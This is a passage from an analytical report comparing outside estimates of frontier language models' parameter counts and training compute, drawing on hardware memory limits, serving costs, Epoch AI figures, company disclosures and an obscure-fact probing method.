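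| Claude Opus 4 | Trainium 2 Ultra, 64 chips | 6 TB | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 chips | 21 TB | 10.5 trillion | 10 trillion |

A company can also chain several systems together, each holding some of the layers, but speed limits the length of the chain. Nesov assumes a target of 80 tokens per second and three tokens per pass, which allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. An H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so reading the parameters, which fill half of it, takes 10 milliseconds in each server. Reading the caches adds 10 milliseconds in total across the chain. A pass takes 30 milliseconds with two servers and 40 with three, so the chain can have at most two. Half the memory of two servers holds 1.3 trillion parameters in FP4.

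A compute-optimal model for the training systems of 2024 would have had 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters, far above that limit. This is a second reason to think GPT-4o was smaller than optimal, and it does not depend on OpenAI's margins.

The limit is soft. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a reader noted that DeepSeek spreads V3 over at least 320 chips in 40 servers when generating text. Nesov accepts that this is economical but considers it much worse than fitting the model into one system. With V3, tokens travel between servers at every layer, and DeepSeek restricted each token to four servers to reduce the traffic. Traffic increases with the number of active parameters. Slow generation also slows reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so fewer rounds fit into the available months.

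OpenAI itself seems to have exceeded the limit with the original GPT-4, if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right. Nesov's explanation is that long reasoning and this kind of training were not yet a concern.

### The dispute over GPT-5

Only the lower end of Nesov's range for GPT-5 comes from the memory rule. He set the upper end at 900 billion parameters because Chinese companies had built good models of roughly that size, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. He expected OpenAI to need no more than that. In autumn 2026 he gave a single estimate of maybe 600 billion.

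A LessWrong commenter argued for about 2 trillion total and 100 billion active parameters. At a conference in March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had shown slides of a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and context lengths of 128,000 or 400,000 tokens, which matched GPT-5's limits in ChatGPT and the API. The commenter added that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has 1.5 TB of memory. Two trillion parameters in FP4 would take up 1 TB and leave the rest for caches. By the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, Microsoft already had more computing power in Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, than in H100-type chips.

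Nesov thought the slides were a holdover from the original GPT-4. The commenter replied that Huang had given that model's size as 1.8 trillion parameters two years earlier, so the 2 trillion figure had to refer to something else. Nesov also argued that when chips are scarce, a flagship model must be able to run on all of a company's chips, because the company can't predict demand. He wrote that doubling a model's size makes it somewhat smarter but triples its cost if it no longer fits on the hardware. The commenter answered that OpenAI had plenty of other work for its older chips, including research, video generation and the GPT-4 series, which many customers were still using in September.

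The commenter has the stronger argument about which chips were available in 2025. But if GPT-5 is GPT-4o's base model with more training on top, as Nesov believes, OpenAI chose its size around the start of 2024, when it had no Blackwell chips to plan for. The slides are still evidence for the larger figure, though Huang did not say which model they showed. The two sides hardly differ on active parameters, since Nesov's estimate from GPT-4o's price is also 100 billion.

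Others agree that GPT-5 was a modest model for its time. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* describes it as smaller than compute-optimal even for the compute of 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* also notes that when a larger model writes some of a smaller one's training text, it is unclear whether the larger model's training compute should count too.

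### Opus 4 and its successors

For Claude Opus 4, Nesov starts from Anthropic's December 2024 statement that its new Amazon data centres would have five times the computing power used to train its "current generation of leading AI models". Nesov takes the new capacity to be 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s in FP8, so the current generation would have used a fifth of that, or about 50,000 H100s. It is unclear which models "current generation" covers, because the largest model Anthropic had released by then was Opus 3. Nesov guesses that Anthropic meant Opus 4 and had already pretrained it.

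Nesov estimates that 50,000 H100s is a quarter of what Mythos 5 used. Active parameters grow with the square root of compute, so with a quarter of the compute, Opus 4 should have half as many as Mythos 5, or 650 billion. At 8x sparsity it would have 5.2 trillion total parameters, but the memory rule allows only 3 trillion on a Trainium 2 Ultra system. Nesov keeps the 650 billion and lowers sparsity to 4.6x. Strictly, lower sparsity also calls for fewer tokens per parameter, which would raise the active parameters somewhat for the same compute.

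He believes that Anthropic used this base model through Opus 4.8. The main evidence against this is Opus 4.7's new tokenizer, which one commenter thought ruled out a common base. Nesov thinks Anthropic could have adapted the first and last few layers to the new tokenizer, though he is not sure how well that works. He also argues that a new base model would probably have been a similar size, because it would have had to run on the same machines and fit the same price tier. Opus 5 was much more capable at the same price, which suggests to him that Anthropic kept the old base until then. He doesn't derive a size for Opus 5 from training compute, because Anthropic very likely overtrained it and probably also taught it to imitate Mythos 5.

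### Mythos 5 and the test by cost

Nesov expects Mythos 5 to be compute-optimal. With 1.3e27 FLOPs and 120 tokens per parameter, it would have 1.3 trillion active parameters and, at 8x sparsity, about 10 trillion in total, which is almost exactly what fits into half of a GB300 rack. The choice of rack is a guess, however. Earlier in 2026, Nesov thought that Anthropic had designed the model for Google's TPUs, and he estimated perhaps 800 billion active parameters because having fewer would make input tokens cheaper.

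He later tested his size estimates for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 by calculating what the models would cost to run. For Mythos 5, processing a million input tokens takes 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million = 2.6e18 FLOPs. A GB300 chip performs 5e15 FLOPs per second in FP8, so at 60% utilisation it would take 0.24 hours to do this. At $3.30 per chip-hour, that costs $0.79.

Memory read speed limits how fast the chips can generate output tokens. Nesov assumes a cache of 230 kilobytes per token and an average request of 500,000 tokens, which makes 115 gigabytes per request. About 87 such requests fit in memory beside the parameters, and each request's share of reading the parameters is another 115 gigabytes. At three tokens per pass, a million output tokens take 333,000 passes of 230 gigabytes each. At 70% of the chip's peak memory speed, this takes 3.8 chip-hours, which cost $12.50.

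| Per million tokens | Estimated cost, input / output | Anthropic's price, input / output | Gross margin, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $0.57 / $9.00 | $5 / $25 | 89% / 64% |
| Mythos 5 | $0.79 / $12.50 | $10 / $50 | 92% / 75% |

The overall margin depends on how customers use the models. Nesov assumes that 98% of tokens are input and that 80% to 95% of those repeat text the system has already processed. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for these repeated tokens, and Nesov counts their cost as zero. Under these assumptions, the gross margin is 83–84% for Opus 4.8 and 88–89% for Mythos 5. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin at over 70% for running its models in April 2026, over 80% for Opus 4.8 through the API in June, and over 85% for the API as a whole in July.

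The agreement only weakly supports the estimated model sizes. Nesov guesses that SemiAnalysis gets some of its margins by comparing Anthropic's revenue with the cost of all the compute it could be using to serve customers. If so, SemiAnalysis estimated that cost from chip counts and rental prices rather than taking it from Anthropic's accounts. Nesov also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the power each Nvidia chip draws to calculate his cost per chip-hour. An error in these shared inputs would shift both sets of margins in the same direction.

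The test is also limited because SemiAnalysis gives minimum margins, which can rule out a larger model but not a smaller one. If Opus 4.8 cost twice as much to run as Nesov estimates, its margin would be about 67%, below the June figure. Nesov calculated that an Opus with only 400 billion active parameters would have a margin of 87–89%, which fits the July figure better than his own guess of 650 billion does.

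Most of the estimated cost comes from output tokens, so it depends on the size of the cache. Nesov assumes a cache size of 0.2 bytes times the square root of the number of active parameters, but among published models the factor ranges from 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.4 for Llama 3 405B. Total parameters have little effect on cost once a model fits on its machine, so the test is little help in determining whether Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters or 5 trillion.

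### The models of late 2026

Nesov's two methods give different sizes for GPT-5.5. Before its release, he guessed 6 to 7 trillion parameters because he expected it to run on Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and half the memory of the earlier GB200 version holds 7 trillion parameters in FP8. The model came out at $5 per million input tokens, the same price as Opus 4.7, and Nesov then placed it in the same weight class as Opus, which he estimates has 3 trillion parameters.

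In autumn 2026 he put Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Astra 6 at 10 to 20 trillion total parameters. Half the memory of a GB300 rack holds about 10 trillion parameters in FP8 or 20 trillion in FP4. OpenAI's next model might have 40 to 60 trillion if OpenAI designs it for Nvidia's Rubin racks. Rubin's memory is much faster, so a chain of four racks is still fast enough, and half of their combined memory holds about 40 trillion parameters in FP8 or 80 trillion in FP4.

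Astra's price may be a poor guide to its size, because the model reportedly uses looped layers, which process each token more than once. Raschka calls this "just a tiny architectural tweak" in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*. Each extra pass through a layer adds computation without adding parameters, so a looped model costs more per token than an ordinary model of the same size. Inferring its active parameters from its price therefore gives too high a number.

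## How the estimates compare with later disclosures and other estimates

Nobody outside the companies can check most of Nesov's estimates. Meta publishes the sizes of its models, Anthropic has made one useful statement about training compute, and Elon Musk has given sizes for several of xAI's models. Estimates for OpenAI's models can be compared only with leaks and other outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOPs. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates total parameters from prices and speeds, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them using questions about obscure facts.

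| Model and quantity | Nesov's estimate | Other figure | Source of the other figure | Did Nesov's come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth, FLOPs | 3e26 or more for Meta's flagship | 5.2e25 | Disclosure: Meta's parameter and token counts, April 2025 | No, he wrote it down after Meta's announcement |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, FLOPs | 1e26–2e26 for Anthropic's next models, end of 2024 | Below 1e26 | Disclosure: Anthropic, early 2025 | Yes, but he did not name the model |
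| Claude Opus 4, FLOPs | The same forecast | 1.5e26 | Estimate: Epoch AI, 2025 | Yes, but he did not name the model |
| GPT-4.5, FLOPs | 2e26–6e26, end of 2024 | 6.4e25 | Estimate: Epoch AI, 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-4, FLOPs | 2e25 | 2.1e25 | Estimate: Epoch AI | No, both follow the 2023 leak |
| GPT-4, active parameters | 170 billion, 2026 | 270 billion | Leak, 2023 | No |
| GPT-4o, total parameters | Maybe 600 billion, autumn 2026 (given for GPT-5, which he thinks has the same base) | 200 billion | Estimate: Erdil, December 2024 | No |
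| GPT-5.5, total parameters | 6–7 trillion before release, about 3 trillion after | 4.7 trillion | Estimate: Li, 2026 | Yes, for the first figure |

### Llama 4

Meta had announced a training run on more than 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected the resulting flagship to take at least 3e26 FLOPs. In April 2025 Meta described Behemoth, a model still in training, with 288 billion active parameters, 2 trillion total parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by 288 billion by 30 trillion gives 5.2e25 FLOPs, about a sixth of the minimum he had expected. Nesov concluded that Meta had in effect postponed the real Llama 4, and that Behemoth was not in the same class as GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

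Nesov's estimate for Behemoth was too high because it assumed too many chips and too long a run. Meta said it was training the model on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 5.2e25 FLOPs take about seven weeks, whereas Nesov assumed 100,000 chips running for three months. He assumed nearly the right speed per chip, 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, which is 400 trillion operations per second.

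But Meta was training in FP8, where 390 trillion is only 20% of the peak. DeepSeek's figures for V3, which was also trained in FP8, are similar. It reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 17% of the peak. DeepSeek used an export version of the H100 with slower links, so its result may not apply to American companies. Meta's result is harder to dismiss. Nesov's FP8 estimates, such as 6e26 for GPT-4.5 and 1.3e27 for Mythos 5, assume 40% of the peak. If those runs also reached only 20%, the true figures are about half as large.

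Nesov's formula for splitting compute between parameters and tokens was much more accurate. It gives 270 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens for 5.2e25 FLOPs at 120 tokens per active parameter, the ratio he had used since early 2025. At 8x sparsity, the model would have 2.1 trillion total parameters. All three numbers are within about 7% of Meta's.

### The ratios that companies chose

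Other models with known figures fit less well.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Sparsity | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Nesov's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked) | 270 billion / 1.8 trillion | 7x | 13 trillion | 48 | 120 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion / 2 trillion | 7x | 30 trillion | 104 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 18x | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 120–240 |
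| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 31x | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 240 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has twice the ratio Nesov would call optimal, and DeepSeek-V3 has roughly twice as well. (When Nesov called V3 10 to 20 times overtrained, he was comparing its 400 tokens per parameter with the 20 to 40 that suit a dense model.)

This does not show that 240 is too low, because companies have other reasons for choosing a ratio. Overtraining makes a model cheaper to serve, and by the Chinchilla formula, doubling the ratio wastes only about 4% of the training compute while cutting active parameters by 30%, a trade most companies would accept. Nesov adds that Chinese companies lacked the compute for many active parameters and made up for it with more total parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot also both used about 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, so the ratio may simply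 reflect how much good text they had.

By the same reasoning, Behemoth's near-perfect match does not prove that 120 is right. Behemoth is a somewhat better test than the Chinese models because Meta intended it mainly as a teacher for its smaller models and had less reason to reduce serving costs.

GPT-4 deviates in the other direction, with 1.6 times as many active parameters as Nesov's formula gives. If 120 is the true optimum, the excess wasted only about 7% of OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI could easily have made this error without noticing. An estimate of active parameters therefore needs a margin of at least a factor of 1.6 in either direction, even when the training compute is known exactly. For Mythos 5, this margin turns the estimate of 1.3 trillion into a range of 0.8 to 2.1 trillion, not counting uncertainty about the chips.

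### What Anthropic and Musk said

Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 1e26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger.

At the end of 2024, Nesov wrote that Anthropic's current or imminent models had probably taken 1e26 to 2e26 FLOPs to train, or two to four months on 50,000 H100s. The next release, Sonnet 3.7, fell below that range, but he had been thinking of a larger model, perhaps the expected Claude 3.5 Opus. His forecast agrees well with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5e26 for Opus 4. Epoch AI labels that figure speculative and considers anything from 5e25 to 2e26 likely.

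In the same comment, Nesov made a bolder forecast that Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would take 5e26 to 1e27 FLOPs to train. By his own later account, Anthropic reached that scale only with Mythos 5 in 2026. As with Llama 4, he had a reasonable idea of how many chips the company would have, but expected it to use them to train one large model sooner than it did.

Anthropic's statement also fits Nesov's estimate of 4e25 for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he derived from a similar remark about cost. Epoch AI used the new statement to estimate a range of 1.1e25 to 1e26 for Sonnet 3.7, with a central estimate of 3.4e25. This range is nearly identical to Nesov's for 3.5 Sonnet because he and Epoch AI both converted tens of millions of dollars into chip-hours.

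In November 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. In 2026 he said that Grok 4.20 had 500 billion. Nesov had not published total parameter counts for these models, but he wrote in early 2025 that Grok 3 was probably overtrained to make it cheap to serve. Musk's figure of 3 trillion is consistent with that, because a compute-optimal model trained with 3e26 FLOPs would have about 5 trillion total parameters at 8x sparsity.

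Grok 3 is a problem for the memory rule, however. Nesov calculates that a chain of H100 servers can serve at most 1.3 trillion parameters at a good speed. Grok 3 had more than twice that many, and xAI released it in February 2025, before the 72-chip racks were available in large numbers. Nesov's explanation for GPT-4, that long reasoning was not yet a concern, doesn't work for Grok 3, which launched with a reasoning version. If xAI accepted the inefficiency, OpenAI may have too, which weakens the case for a GPT-5 of only 600 billion parameters.

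Musk has also said that xAI is training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters. Nesov used this as evidence that the industry was working at a scale of 5 to 10 trillion, so it does not independently confirm his estimate of 10 trillion for Mythos 5.

Musk's figures for Anthropic's models, about 1 trillion parameters for Sonnet and 5 trillion for Opus, are a competitor's guesses and deserve much less weight than his figures for Grok. His guess for Opus happens to be close to the 5.2 trillion that Nesov gets from his formula before applying the memory rule.

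### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI calculates training compute from parameters and tokens where it can, and otherwise from chips and training time or from cost. Much of its evidence is the same as Nesov's. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP on the training hardware and duration, so the agreement with Nesov's 2e25 adds no new support. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Nesov took one of his two chip counts from a SemiAnalysis figure that Epoch AI had quoted. Epoch AI estimated 5e25 from hardware details and benchmark scores, while Nesov estimated 8e25.

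Epoch AI and Nesov both base their Grok 3 estimates on the Memphis cluster and xAI's statements. Epoch AI's estimate is 4.6e26 and Nesov's is 3e26, a gap that different assumptions about training time and utilisation could easily explain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 1e26.

When Epoch AI knows too little about how a model was trained, it estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute on the curve that matches the model's score, and takes the median over all benchmarks. In checks on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

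This method needs no chip counts, so it is a more independent test of Nesov's estimates, and they match its results poorly. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o is 3.8e25, compared with Nesov's 1e26 in BF16. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4e25, about a fifth of Nesov's BF16 figure of 3e26 and about a tenth of his FP8 figure.

There is good reason to distrust the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5. The largest model in the accuracy checks was Llama 3 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOPs, so the method is untested at the scale Nesov proposes. Scores also follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, so near the top a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. However, one known bias counts against Nesov's estimate. Training methods improve over time, so a newer model scores higher with the same compute and appears to have used more than it did. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini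 2.0 Pro for that reason.

Later in 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 1.4e26 FLOPs in BF16 or 2.9e26 in FP8. Nesov's estimate for each format is about twice the corresponding figure. The cost was a rough illustration, but it suggests that Epoch AI no longer estimated the compute at 6.4e25 FLOPs.

Epoch AI and Nesov agree that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but for different reasons. Nesov argues that OpenAI's hardware required a small model. Epoch AI emphasises the new methods of training models to reason, which it thinks allowed OpenAI to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare. Epoch AI says serving costs may have played a part,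 but OpenAI could also have lowered those by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If Epoch AI is right, the memory of an H100 server is not a reliable basis for estimating GPT-5's size.

Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a much lower estimate of GPT-4o's size than Nesov did. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil modelled the cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour, and found that a copy an eighth of the size would fit GPT-4o's speed and price. That implies about 200 billion total parameters, which Erdil said could easily be off by a factor of two. If GPT-4o also kept GPT-4's sparsity, it would have 34 billion active parameters, about a third of Nesov's 100 billion.

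The two estimates start from different evidence, since Nesov used the input price of Llama 3 405B, whose size is public, for comparison. In a follow-up, Epoch AI explained that MoE models cost more to run than dense models with the same number of active parameters, but less than dense models with the same total. A model's price therefore depends on both numbers, which makes its size harder to infer from price, though Nesov's use of input prices reduces this problem.

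### Counting obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, rather than from prices or hardware. A model can't deduce the year in which an obscure college opened, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it. According to earlier research, language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. Scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size, and Li used this line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Among MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%, so the method is more useful for estimating total parameters, the number for which Nesov has the least evidence.

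The paper's first version, from April 2026, gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Two critics reran the code and found that these numbers depended on a scoring error. The scoring subtracts a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess more often, and so flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, each additional point of score corresponds to a larger increase in size. The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

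Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 sixfold, to 1.5 trillion parameters. The critics did not believe that number either. They accepted that factual knowledge grows with model size, but took the large drop as a sign that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of the largest models.

Li revised the paper in response to the critics, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing defective questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which includes both of Nesov's figures for the model. Only two sizes of open model in the fit reach a trillion parameters, so estimates for much larger models are extrapolations.

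Musk's figures allow a rare check of Li's estimates for closed models. Li's revised estimate for Grok 3 and Grok 4 is about 2 trillion parameters, while Musk said 3 trillion. For Grok 4.20, Li estimates 689 billion and Musk said 500 billion. The estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, which is good for such a crude method, though all these models come from one company.

Anthropic's models are harder to measure because they often decline to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, a gap that would imply Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller if refusals were ignored. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals, because Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in one of the harder tiers, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds, so the revised figure of 1.6 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 is compatible with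 Nesov's 3 trillion.

Li's data conflict more clearly with Nesov's belief that several generations of models share a base. When two independently trained models both get a rare fact wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer, whereas models with the same weights do so 30% to 55% of the time. Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer in 89% of cases, but Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so in 9%, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in none. Consecutive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 matched in less than 10% of cases. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which do share a base, matched in 23%.

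Each comparison uses at most a few dozen questions, and Li concedes that heavy further training could make an old base look new. The test also produces false matches, since GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 matched in 38% of cases. The test is still evidence against Nesov's account of both families. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had new bases, their price changes may reflect changes in size, and prices would be a better guide to the size of OpenAI's models than his account implies.
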